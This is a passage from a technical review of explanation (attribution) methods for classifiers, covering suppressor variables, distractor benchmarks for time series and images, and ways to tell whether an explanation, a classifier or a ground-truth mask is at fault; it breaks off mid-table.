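CoLaX had the highest AUPRC on all four of ShapeX's datasets, with 0.933 on MCC-E, 0.977 on MCC-H, 0.723 on MTC-E and 0.920 on MTC-H. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 30% over the strongest baseline, which was always ShapeX. That equals about 0.20 in AUPRC. On real heartbeat data with expert annotations, CoLaX's lead was small, 0.741 against 0.723, and ShapeX did better on the paper's two other measures.

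### Whether the data contain any context

Zhang and colleagues say that identical motifs change relevance across contexts in their synthetic benchmarks, but the datasets don't seem to fit this description. They are the four from ShapeX, and the paper's appendix describes them only by the count or type of the motifs and by their height. When Zhang and colleagues discuss the results, they single out the equal-height versions as the ones where identical patterns occur in different contexts, but neither paper describes any difference between these and the raised versions except height.

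The count datasets involve context only on a generous reading. If one class had one motif and the other had two, what a motif indicated would depend on whether the series contained another. But all the motifs in a series would still matter equally, and a correct map would highlight every one. The type datasets don't need context.

The ablations, which remove or replace parts of CoLaX, point the same way. These are the AUPRC values on the two count datasets:

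| Version | MCC-E | MCC-H |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 |
| Random patterns | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Random context | 0.586 | 0.936 |
| No context branch | 0.290 | 0.902 |
| Same pattern weights for every series | 0.284 | 0.785 |
| ShapeX, for comparison | 0.641 | 0.811 |

Removing the context branch lowers AUPRC by 48.9% on average across the four datasets, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that local patterns alone are insufficient. But the loss is severe on MCC-E and slight on MCC-H. The same rule determines the labels in both, so if the rule made context necessary, the loss should be severe on both. The branch seems to help mainly with finding motifs that don't stand out from the wave.

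Random context is even harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. It contains no information about the series, but on MCC-E it gives twice the AUPRC of having no context branch. ShapeX also has no context branch and scores higher still, so CoLaX without the branch may simply be a badly weakened method. The branch may partly make up for a term missing from CoLaX's training loss. ShapeX has a loss that keeps its shapelets different from one another, and its score collapsed without it. Nobody has tested whether the context branch has a similar effect in CoLaX.

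The best evidence that context helps is the comparison with fixed pattern weights, which are the same for every series. Full CoLaX raises the average AUPRC from 0.637 to 0.888, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the weights to each input. Almost two thirds of this gain comes from MCC-E. On MTC-E, fixed weights reach 0.660, close to the full method's 0.723, while removing the context branch without replacing it gives only about 0.24. Most of that drop can't be due to a lack of context, because the version with fixed weights has no context either.

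The paper also combines MCC-E and MTC-H into a two-channel dataset whose four classes depend on the combination of motifs in the two channels. CoLaX's lead over ShapeX is smaller on this dataset, at 0.535 to 0.488. A classifier has to use both channels, but the paper again describes no motif that is irrelevant in some series and decisive in others.

### What real data can add

Real series could supply the missing contexts, but the usual benchmark, a large public collection of time series called the UCR archive, is poorly suited to this. Huang and colleagues report occlusion tests on 112 of its datasets, and Zhang and colleagues used 36. According to *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), every series in the archive has been cut out of its original recording, and many datasets are also aligned to a common reference point. Tests on the archive therefore don't show whether a method can locate a pattern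 in a longer stream.

For about a third of those 112 datasets, rearranging the time steps of every series in the same random order barely changes a classifier's accuracy. *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (2025) gives the example of Strawberry, a set of spectra in which each step is the same wavelength in every series. A classifier can treat such data as a table with one column per step, which makes it easy to ignore a look-alike pattern in another column. Good results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence of good results on patterns whose position varies between series.

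Evidence from real data is also mixed on whether segments need to follow patterns. When Huang and colleagues replaced ShapeX's segments with equal-length ones on two datasets, the results got clearly worse. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of dividing a series on five datasets with four classifiers and found that equal-length segments beat most of the alternatives. They also found that the number of segments mattered more than how they were chosen.

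The two results are compatible. The alternatives that Papadeas and colleagues tested don't learn class patterns and mostly cut a series where its statistics change. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also cuts at such points, after grouping channels that depend on each other. ShapeX learns from the labels which patterns to look for. That may lead to better segments, but it also means that the method already has much of the information about which patterns matter before it queries the classifier.

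### Do segment methods solve the problem?

Adding a slowly rising or falling background turns the two-bump example into a proper test. Each series again has two identical bumps at random positions, each pointing up or down at random. The direction of the earlier bump determines the label if the background rises, and the direction of the later bump determines it if the background falls. A classifier can now reach 100% accuracy, but one that ignores the background is still limited to 75%. Accuracy well above 75% therefore proves that the network uses the background.

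Segment methods could do well here. Suppose the background rises, each bump is its own segment, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 when the earlier bump is missing. Flattening the earlier bump lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, whether or not the later one is present. Flattening the later bump changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0, as they should be. This works because the background stays in place, as it does in CoLaX. The background gets no credit, although it determines which bump counts, so the map would show where the evidence is but not why it matters there.

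If the method also hides the background, the distractor can get credit even from a perfect classifier. This example treats the background as a third part of the series and assumes that the classifier gives the best possible estimate from the parts it can see. When both bumps point up, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the earlier bump, 0.125 for the later one and 0 for the background. The later bump, which is the distractor, gets a quarter of the credit because it is useful evidence whenever the background is hidden.

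All of this depends on both bumps becoming segments. If the search merges them, they share the credit. If it drops the distractor, the map looks perfect whether or not the classifier relies on the distractor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaX may miss features that are spurious or specific to a classifier, because it learns its patterns separately from that classifier. In their comparison on a set of heartbeats, ShapeX's shapelets responded mostly to the last few steps, where resampling the beats to equal length can leave artifacts, and CoLaX's patterns did not. They count this in CoLaX's favor, but note that it doesn't measure how faithfully either method explains a classifier. If the classifier had learned to use those artifacts, a method that avoided them would hide the fault.

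The test with the rising and falling background can separate the search's contribution from the classifier's. The designer trains a second classifier on the same series with the rule reversed, so that the later bump counts when the background rises. The explanation method keeps the patterns it learned from the original labels. The credit should now move from one bump to the other in every series. If it stays where it was, the map reflects the labels the method learned from rather than the classifier.

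## Signals unrelated to the class that the classifier still needs

Suppose a pressure sensor on a pump reads +1 when a valve is open and −1 when it is closed, plus a drift that depends on temperature. A second sensor, sealed off from the pump, records only the drift. A classifier can always tell whether the valve is open by subtracting the second reading from the first. Readings of 6 and 5 give 1, so the valve is open, and readings of 4 and 5 give −1, so it is closed. The second reading alone gives no information about the valve, but the classifier needs it because the first alone is ambiguous. A 4 could mean an open valve with a drift of 3 or a closed one with a drift of 5.

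In the first case, input times gradient would give the two channels scores of 6 and −5, so the second channel gets 45% of the credit by absolute value. That channel is independent of the label, as a distractor must be, but this classifier fails without it.

The second channel is therefore a suppressor variable. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a variable that has zero correlation with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression when added.

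### Deriving the best weights

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a noisier version, in which the second channel tracks the drift imperfectly. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are x = az + η with a = (1, 0), or written out:

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c.

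A linear classifier can subtract k times the second channel from the first, which gives z + (η₁ − kη₂). Changing k doesn't affect the signal z, so the best k leaves the least noise. The noise variance, s₁² − 2kcs₁s₂ + k²s₂², is smallest when k = c·s₁/s₂, so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). The remaining noise variance is s₁²(1 − c²).

With s₁ = s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the weights are (1, −0.8), and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.6. Accuracy is 84% with the first channel alone, 50% (chance) with the second alone, and 95% with both. The example also meets the classical definition, since the share of variance that a regression explains rises from 0.50 to 0.74.

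The suppressor can even have the larger weight. With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, its weight is about twice that of the informative channel. This ratio depends partly on the units. Recording the suppressor in units twice as large would halve its values and double its weight without changing any prediction.

### Which methods give the second channel credit

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues work out what common methods return for the best classifier. For the input (2, 1) and the weights (1, −0.8), the classifier's output is 1.2, and the scores are:

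| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, treating the channels as independent | 2 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| Shuffling a channel (points of accuracy lost) | 45 | 17 |
| Pattern | 1.36 | 0 |

(The paper's printed formulas for integrated gradients and Pattern contain slips, which these numbers correct. The slips don't affect which methods credit the suppressor.)

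The first four methods depend on what the classifier would do if only the second channel changed. LIME belongs with them, because on a linear classifier it roughly recovers the classifier's weights. Shuffling the second channel between examples lowers accuracy to 78%, which is worse than not having the channel at all, because the classifier then subtracts another example's noise.

SHAP can also fill in a hidden channel with its expected value given the other channel. When the first channel reads 2, the expected value of the second is about 0.83, so a reading of 1 is close to expected and gets little credit. A reading of −1 would be much further from the expected value and would score 0.73. Allowing for the correlation therefore reduces the suppressor's credit in typical cases but doesn't remove it.

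Pattern gives the second channel a score of exactly zero. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, so each channel's score is its covariance with the classifier's output. For the second channel this is 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0, because the subtraction leaves the output uncorrelated with that channel. FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with the value of a channel, gives zero for the same reason.

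A suitable baseline can do this for integrated gradients as well. In the pump example, a baseline of (5, 5) has the same drift as the recording but no signal, and the scores become 1 and 0 instead of 6 and −5. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the drift first.

Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would flip the decision, also involve the suppressor. From (2, 1), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (1.27, 1.59), so the suggested change includes raising the second reading. In the pump example, raising that reading would move the classifier toward "closed" without affecting the valve.

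### Two blobs that share a corner

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested these effects on simulated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class feature consists of two blobs of opposite sign in the upper left and lower left corners, and both change sign with the class. A distractor of randomly varying strength fills the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated Gaussian noise covers the whole image. The class feature and the distractor overlap in the upper left, so a classifier can use the upper right to estimate the distractor's strength and subtract it from the upper left.

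The mask contains only the class feature, so any importance a map assigns to the right half of the image counts as false. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which reached almost perfect accuracy at the highest strength. They scored the maps by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking of the pixels and 1 for a perfect one.

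LIME and two methods that shuffle pixel values leveled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. The shuffling methods and LRP assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which holds only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which holds only the class feature. The failures got worse in a variant without the lower left blob, as expected if the classifier then had to rely more on the subtraction.

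The ranking partly follows from how the study defines a correct map. The mask records which pixels are associated with the label, and Pattern estimates that association. Computing each pixel's covariance with the true label, without any classifier, would probably score just as well. The benchmark therefore shows that many methods credit suppressors, but it can't show that the top-ranked methods describe the classifier better. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images, which suggests that the maps mostly reflect the statistics of the training set.

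### Tetris shapes on a smooth background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) moved to tasks that a linear classifier can't solve. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes (Tetris pieces). In the RIGID task, which is the closest to a distractor test, the shape determines the class and appears at a random position and rotation. In the XOR task, both shapes appear at fixed positions, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. The paper also includes a linear task and one in which the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.

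The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels vary together, so a pixel just outside the shape is correlated with the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor.

The study compared 16 attribution methods on networks with at least 80% accuracy. In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the effect on relevance mass accuracy was strongest in the RIGID task. On smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges and does not use the classifier, beat nearly all the attribution methods in both the RIGID and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but poorly when the shapes moved around.

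Clark, Wilming and Haufe attribute the worse maps to suppressors. That is plausible, but they chose the signal strength separately for each background to keep the tasks solvable, so in the RIGID task it differed as well as the correlation of the noise. It was 0.575 with white noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. The XOR task makes for a fairer comparison because the signal strength was 0.1 with both. The edge filter succeeds because smoothing removes the edges from the background and leaves those of the shape, which makes the shape easy to find.

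Another idea is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests this on smoothed backgrounds using whitening, which makes the inputs uncorrelated. In the two-channel example, a common symmetric form of whitening would turn the inputs into roughly 0.80x₁ − 0.30x₂ and −0.30x₁ + 1.18x₂. The new second channel would contain some of x₁ and therefore some information about the label. An explanation that credits this channel would no longer be wrong, but it would not be crediting the original sensor.

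### Turning a local model's weights into patterns

PatternLocal, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extends Pattern to single predictions of non-linear classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the classifier's behavior around the input of interest, using LIME or a similar method.
2. Take real examples from the training data and weight them by their similarity to that input.
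3. Compute the linear model's output for each example, ỹ = wᵀx.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with ỹ, divided by the variance of ỹ plus a constant λ that keeps the result stable.

Step 4 uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, so that the map still depends on the classifier.

The paper illustrates the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and d is noise. The best classifier uses x₃ to cancel the noise and computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its gradient is proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the scores are (−1, 2, 3), and the suppressor, x₃, gets the highest. PatternLocal changes the scores to (−1, 2, 0).

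The suppressor gets exactly zero credit only if the neighborhood in step 2 is large. The paper's derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a small neighborhood, however, the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so the covariance step returns the original weights. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d all have a standard deviation of 1 and the similarity weights follow a bell curve. The suppressor then gets about 4% of the credit if the curve has a width of 5, and a third if it has a width of 1. The gradient gives it half. A user therefore has to choose between explaining one region of a non-linear classifier and removing the suppressor.

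On the tetromino images, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and RIGID tasks, although edge filters matched or beat it on RIGID with smoothed noise. The paper also ran the control that XAI-TRIS lacked, holding the signal strength constant on the XOR task while gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse, which is good evidence that suppressors cause much of the false credit in that task.

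However, the paper tuned the methods' settings against the ground-truth masks, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient and DeepLift had none.

The second benchmark consists of brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each, and the class depends on whether the lesions are compact or irregular. These are the average shares of credit that fell outside the lesions, first for the full maps and then for only the scores above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1:

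| Method | Full map | Scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 96.9% | 82.7% |
| LIME | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Plain gradient | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 89.4% | 53.8% |
| Laplace filter | 95.6% | 100% |

PatternLocal hardly improves on LIME over the full map, but it does better than LIME among the highest scores. Integrated gradients put less credit outside the lesions than PatternLocal in both columns, though its results with the threshold vary enormously between scans. PatternLocal's highest scores were closer to the lesions on average than any other method's. Still, the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods doesn't hold for this dataset.

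### Brain recordings

All of these benchmarks use images or simulated inputs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for time series, although the motivation comes partly from brain recordings. The PatternLocal paper gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region. A typical explanation map would highlight both regions.

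Some neuroimaging studies convert weights into patterns. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does this for classifiers trained on connections between brain regions, because the raw weights have no direct physiological meaning. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* does the same for a model that predicts age, by computing the covariance between each connection and the predicted age. No one knows the true set of relevant connections in either case, so these studies show that the conversion is practical but not that it is accurate.

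The nearest discussion for EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, is *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*. It mostly concerns forward models, which predict the brain's response from the sound. Their weights are easier to interpret, but the paper warns that correlations between features of the sound can still distort them. It also advises checking how well a model predicts new data before interpreting its weights.

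### Is credit to a suppressor false?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation is wrong to highlight a signal that the classifier needs but that is unrelated to the class, at least for most of the purposes people have in mind. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which any input that a method gives a significant score must be associated with the outcome. They think users already assume this. A radiologist who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a classifier that works well. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease may pursue a variable unrelated to it. If blood pressure predicts a disease and normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age only to correct the reading, but a high score for age makes age look like a risk factor.

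These signals also make it unclear what it means for a classifier to use an input. In the pump example, both sensors drift together when the temperature changes, and the subtraction cancels the drift. Across all real recordings, the classifier's output is independent of the second channel. That channel affects the output only if someone edits it without changing the first, which produces a pair of readings that would not normally occur.

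The opposite view is strongest when sensors fail. If the second channel of the noisy example gets stuck at 3, the classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 54%. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for that channel would have had no reason to protect it. The opposite view also applies to a medical model that corrects a marker for the patient's sex. Two patients of different sexes with the same reading get different outputs, and a hospital may want to know this even if the correction is justified.

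*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses a formal version of this view, an axiom called Dummy. If changing an input never changes the model's output, that input must get a score of zero. Methods that rely on correlations in the data can violate it, and Pattern is one of them. The table compares the best classifier with one that ignores the second channel:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gradient | Pattern |
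|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 95% | (1, −0.8) | (1.36, 0) |
| x₁ | 84% | (1, 0) | (2, 0.8) |

Pattern assigns no importance to the second channel when the classifier needs it, but substantial importance when the classifier doesn't use it. The second result also violates the association property, because the channel is still independent of the label. Pattern removes a suppressor completely only if the classifier has learned to cancel the noise completely, which a trained network may not have done.

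The association property is also a problem when features interact. In the XOR task, each tetromino is positive half the time in both classes, so neither one alone is associated with the label. Taken literally, the property would rule out crediting either tetromino, even though only the two together determine the class. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting features that are "associated to it by construction." The same problem arises in time series, since no single step of a sine burst reveals its frequency.

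*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) acknowledges that looking at one input at a time is not enough and proposes using causal knowledge instead. In its example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if the patient ate no carbohydrates, 15% if the intake was 50, and almost zero if it was 100. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a high carbohydrate intake look protective against diabetes.

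Their method calculates what would happen if one set the other inputs by hand instead of observing them. Setting glucose by hand cuts its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. This requires a correct causal diagram, which the designer of a synthetic dataset has but most users don't.

Even with a correct diagram, the paper's formula can treat equivalent signals differently. Suppose a program chooses the direction of one bump at random, then makes a second bump match it in class A and oppose it in class B. The formula gives credit only to the second bump, although the two are interchangeable in the data. If the program had chosen the second bump's direction first, the credit would go to the first bump instead.

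Benchmarks also differ on this question. *Regional Explanations* (2026) defines true importance by what the model computes, as the absolute product of each input and its coefficient. The scores of 2 and −0.8 from input times gradient are exactly right under that definition, but 29% of the same map is false by the standard of the linear benchmark.

A single score per input can't show both whether the input is associated with the class and whether the classifier uses it. Someone looking for signs of a disease needs to know about association. A distractor test is supposed to check whether a map describes the classifier, so it makes more sense there to accept credit to a suppressor as correct. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that influence on the output can matter for debugging, and suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only the inputs that pass both criteria. That would drop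 the second sensor from the map, leaving the engineer no better off.

Reporting both the gradient and the association with the label would be more informative. A high gradient with no association suggests a suppressor or an interaction, while a high gradient with a clear association suggests real evidence or a shortcut. Clark and colleagues note that their watermarks can receive high scores even when they only help to cancel noise, and that attribution maps alone can't distinguish this from a learned shortcut. Direct tests of reliance can't distinguish the two either, because the classifier relies on the watermark in both cases.

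### When an added distractor becomes a suppressor

Independence from the label is not enough to make a distractor useless. It must also be independent of the rest of the series within each class. If d is the distractor and r is everything else, the condition is

p(d, r | y) = p(d) · p(r | y)

When this holds, p(d) is the same for every class and cancels out, so P(y | d, r) = P(y | r) and the best classifier can ignore the distractor. A randomly drawn pulse meets the condition if it occupies its own stretch of a series with independent noise. In the two-channel formula, this is the case c = 0, where the best weight is zero.

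The condition fails when a distractor overlaps the class feature. Suppose a distractor of random height covers 20 steps, and the class feature lies under ten of them. The other ten steps reveal the distractor's height, so the classifier can subtract it where the two overlap, just as it subtracts the drift in the pump example. In *EXACT*, a platform that collects such benchmarks, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point to the same mechanism in the two-blob images, where the shared corner makes the distractor a suppressor. A disturbance that reaches two channels at once has the same effect if one of them contains the class feature.

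Correlated background noise can create suppressors without any distractor. If the class feature is a single step and the noise at the next step has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise under the feature, the two-channel calculation applies unchanged, and the next step gets a weight of −0.8. FreqSum's slow waves may have the same effect. Each wave continues on both sides of a sine burst, so a network could use the surrounding steps to subtract it, although a network that filters by frequency would not need to.

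Preprocessing can also make a distractor affect a class feature that the designer kept separate from it. A distractor of height 3 that fills 10 of 100 steps raises the series' average by 0.3. Subtracting each series' average then lowers the whole series, including the class feature, by an extra 0.3. If the classes differ in the height of that feature, the classifier can use the distractor to correct for the shift, though it can also use the background level.

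Even the usual rule that a distractor can't overlap the class feature creates a slight dependence between them, because the distractor's position shows where the feature can't be. This adds almost nothing when the feature is easy to find, but when the feature is faint, ruling out part of the series helps the classifier, and an explanation that gives the distractor some credit is then correct.

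## Whether the explanation, the classifier or the ground-truth mask is wrong

A map can highlight a distractor for three reasons. The attribution method may wrongly highlight a distractor that the classifier ignores. The classifier may use the distractor, in which case the map is right and the classifier is flawed. Or the mask may omit real evidence, because the supposed distractor helps predict the class, as suppressors do. The localization score is low in all three cases, so a low score doesn't show which one occurred.

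### Three classifiers and one map

Suppose the class feature points up in class A (f = 1) and down in class B (f = −1). A distractor of another shape also points up or down (d = 1 or −1). In the series being explained, both point up, and a map gives the distractor a third of the credit.

Three classifiers could have produced this map. Each computes the log-odds of class A, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of class A. The first computes 3f, the second 2f + d, and the third f + 2d. The third learned its rule from faulty data, in which a programming error made the distractor point the same way as the class feature in 90% of the series. The log-odds are 3 in every case, so all three classifiers give class A a probability of 0.95.

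| Rule | Output | Distractor removed | Distractor flipped | Test accuracy | Accuracy after redrawing distractors | Correct distractor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3f | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2f + d | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | 1/3 |
| f + 2d | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 90% | 50% | 2/3 |

The map is wrong about the first classifier. It is exactly right about the second, which relies on a useless pattern even though it labels every example correctly. For the third, the map assigns too little importance to the distractor. The fault in that case is in the data, because the distractor did predict the class and the mask omitted it.

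Accuracy after redrawing the distractor distinguishes a wrong classifier from a wrong mask. If a distractor is independent of both the label and the rest of the series, replacing it with a fresh random draw produces another series from the same distribution. Individual outputs may change, but average accuracy can't, except by chance. If accuracy falls, the original distractor carried information. Accuracy also falls when suppressors are redrawn, because the classifier depends on their original values.

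### A procedure for separating the causes

1. Check that the classifier is accurate on series it has not seen.
2. Remove, move or redraw only the distractor, and record how much the output changes for each series. Then compute accuracy over the whole set of redrawn series.
3. Apply the attribution method to a model with a known rule.
4. Compute maps for copies of the same series without distractors, and compare all the maps with random ones.

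If step 2 leaves the outputs unchanged, the explanation method is probably wrong, and step 3 shows whether it makes the same mistake elsewhere. If the outputs change but accuracy doesn't, the classifier relies on a pattern that doesn't improve its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the distractor belongs in the ground-truth mask.

Step 2 should use the average absolute change, because rises and falls cancel out in a plain average. For the series above, a random redraw flips the second classifier's distractor half the time, which gives an average absolute change of 0.11. Log-odds are also safer than probabilities when the classifier is very confident. A fall in probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975 is the same loss of evidence as a fall from 0.88 to 0.50, even though it looks negligible.

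Step 4 catches a case that step 2 can miss. A map scores time steps, and the steps under a distractor also contain background, which may hold evidence of its own, like the unmarked offset in the AnchorMoE data. Redrawing the distractor leaves that evidence in place, so the outputs stay the same and the explanation seems wrong even if it isn't. Suppose a distractor covers ten of a series' 100 steps, and those ten receive 30% of the credit. If they receive 10% in the copy without the distractor, the distractor accounts for the other 20 percentage points. If they still receive 30%, the credit comes from something else, which the designer can look for by swapping in background from a series of the other class.

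### What high accuracy can prove

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to any benchmark with one fixed answer per input. They argue that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, a principle they call model relativism. If two classifiers reach the same label in different ways, their correct explanations differ, and a single mask can't match both. They deal only with tabular data, but the objection applies equally to time series.

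The usual reply, which Baer gives in the xaitimesynth paper, is that a highly accurate model probably relies on the only informative feature. As described earlier, this argument can fail because the generator may have left a shortcut in the data, and because a classifier such as 2f + d can have perfect accuracy and still use the distractor.

Even without a generator fault, a network can solve the task in an unexpected way. In *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025) looked for recurring patterns, or concepts, in the internal activations of convolutional networks and estimated how much each concept mattered. In one dataset, class 0 contains an inserted pattern and class 1 contains only background. All the networks reached 100% validation accuracy. In the example the paper discusses, the most important concept was the uninterrupted background.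 The network relied mostly on whether the background was interrupted, and less on the inserted pattern itself.

Another dataset has an upward bump in class 0 and a downward bump in class 1. The example network relied mainly on whether the downward bump was present, even though giving each class a pattern should remove the need to detect an absence. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that a model needs only N − 1 patterns to tell N classes apart. To establish that a series has no downward bump, a network has to check the whole series, including any distractor. A map that assigns some importance to the distractor could therefore be correct.

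These findings come from gradients and activations, so they are explanations too and could be wrong. The study did not remove the patterns to see whether the outputs changed. Still, the classifier may treat an uninterrupted background as a sign of class 1, which is a reason to put distractors in the training data. When distractors interrupt the background in both classes, that sign is no longer reliable.

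A mask can also cover more than a classifier needs, as with the blocks in the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues. For this reason, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, consider precision and recall misleading as measures of faithfulness. A map therefore shouldn't have to highlight the whole mask, but it is still wrong if it highlights a distractor that the classifier ignores.

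Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that doesn't use ground-truth masks. For each input, it finds the most similar examples in the dataset, comparing only the few features that the explanation ranks highest. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for these examples match its prediction for the input.

AXE would need changes to work in a distractor test. It compares the same feature across examples, but when patterns move, step 37 holds a bump in one series and noise in the next. It also measures how well a feature predicts the model's label, not how much the model relies on that feature. If one column of a table duplicates another, AXE rates both equally, even if the model uses only one. AXE would also rate the distractor as useless, because it never changes the label that 2f + d assigns.

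### When the distractor favors one class

The procedure assumes that distractors occur equally often in every class. *CENDRe*, a later concept extraction study by the same three researchers, varies this balance. In one group of datasets, one class has a square and the other a circle, and a triangle is the confounder. In a second group, the classes have a triangle and a circle, and the square is the confounder. The confounder's presence in the two classes is 40/60, 50/50 or 60/40, which gives six datasets of 1,000 series each.

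At 50/50, the third shape, the confounder, carries no information about the label. At 60/40, its presence or absence alone is enough to guess the class correctly 60% of the time. How much this helps a classifier depends on how clear the main shapes are. If the main shapes alone give a probability of 0.80 for the class where the confounder is more common, its presence raises that to 0.86 and its absence lowers it to 0.73. If they give 0.99, its presence adds only about 0.003. Learning the confounder therefore helps a network trained on faint shapes but barely helps one trained on clear shapes.

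The study ran three kinds of network with three random seeds on the six datasets. The concept extraction methods ranked similarly with and without confounders. The paper pools the three ratios, so this result doesn't show whether a 60/40 confounder received more importance than a 50/50 one. According to the paper, unbalanced ratios should penalize a method more heavily for picking out the third shape. That seems unfair, because at those ratios the network can benefit from using the shape, so reporting it could be correct.

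A second experiment in the paper comes closer to a distractor test. Each class has its own frequency band, and in half of the datasets the generator also adds a third band, equally often in both classes. The paper's importance score measures how closely the important concepts match the marked bands, where 1 is best. With the third band, the score for the default version of the method fell from 0.802 to 0.776, from 0.820 to 0.792, and from 0.791 to 0.770. Each drop is within the margin of error for 33 runs, but the score fell in all three comparisons. This suggests that a balanced distractor has a small effect, although part of it may come from the networks, which were trained anew for each dataset.

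Random insertion balances distractors across classes only on average. With 400 training series per class, chance typically produces a gap of about 3 percentage points between classes in how often the distractor appears. That is far below the 20 points of a 60/40 ratio, but the gap grows in smaller datasets. A designer can avoid it by inserting the distractor into the same share of series in each class.

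### Changing the distractor without breaking the series

When a test overwrites part of a series, the result can depend more on the replacement values than on the part they replace. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that the most common measure based on overwriting is misleading on time series, because it tests only the steps that a map ranks highest. If overwriting the lowest-ranked steps harms the prediction just as much, the fall in output is little evidence for or against the map.

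In 2025, Šimić and colleagues compared 23 ways of overwriting a series, using 12 attribution methods, five types of network and five datasets. No replacement was best everywhere, because the best one depended on both the data and what the model had learned. With an unsuitable replacement, the predicted class's probability could drop from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, whether or not the overwritten steps were relevant. The researchers recommend using several replacements and comparing the effects on high-ranked and low-ranked steps. They also criticize training with random corruption because it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

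Baer and colleagues compared such scores with known feature locations. They used the degradation score, which is computed by overwriting a series twice, once starting with the steps that the map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. The score is the average difference between the two resulting probabilities. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when overwriting the top-ranked steps first lowers the probability more.

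In the eight datasets, the feature was either taller or longer in class 1 than in class 0. Maps located the feature better in class 1 on seven datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The table shows one case, with sine waves of different heights in the two classes, maps from occlusion, and a degradation score that uses zeros as replacements. ResNet is a residual network, and InceptionTime is a network with filters of several lengths.

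| Network | Normalized AUPRC, class 0 | Normalized AUPRC, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
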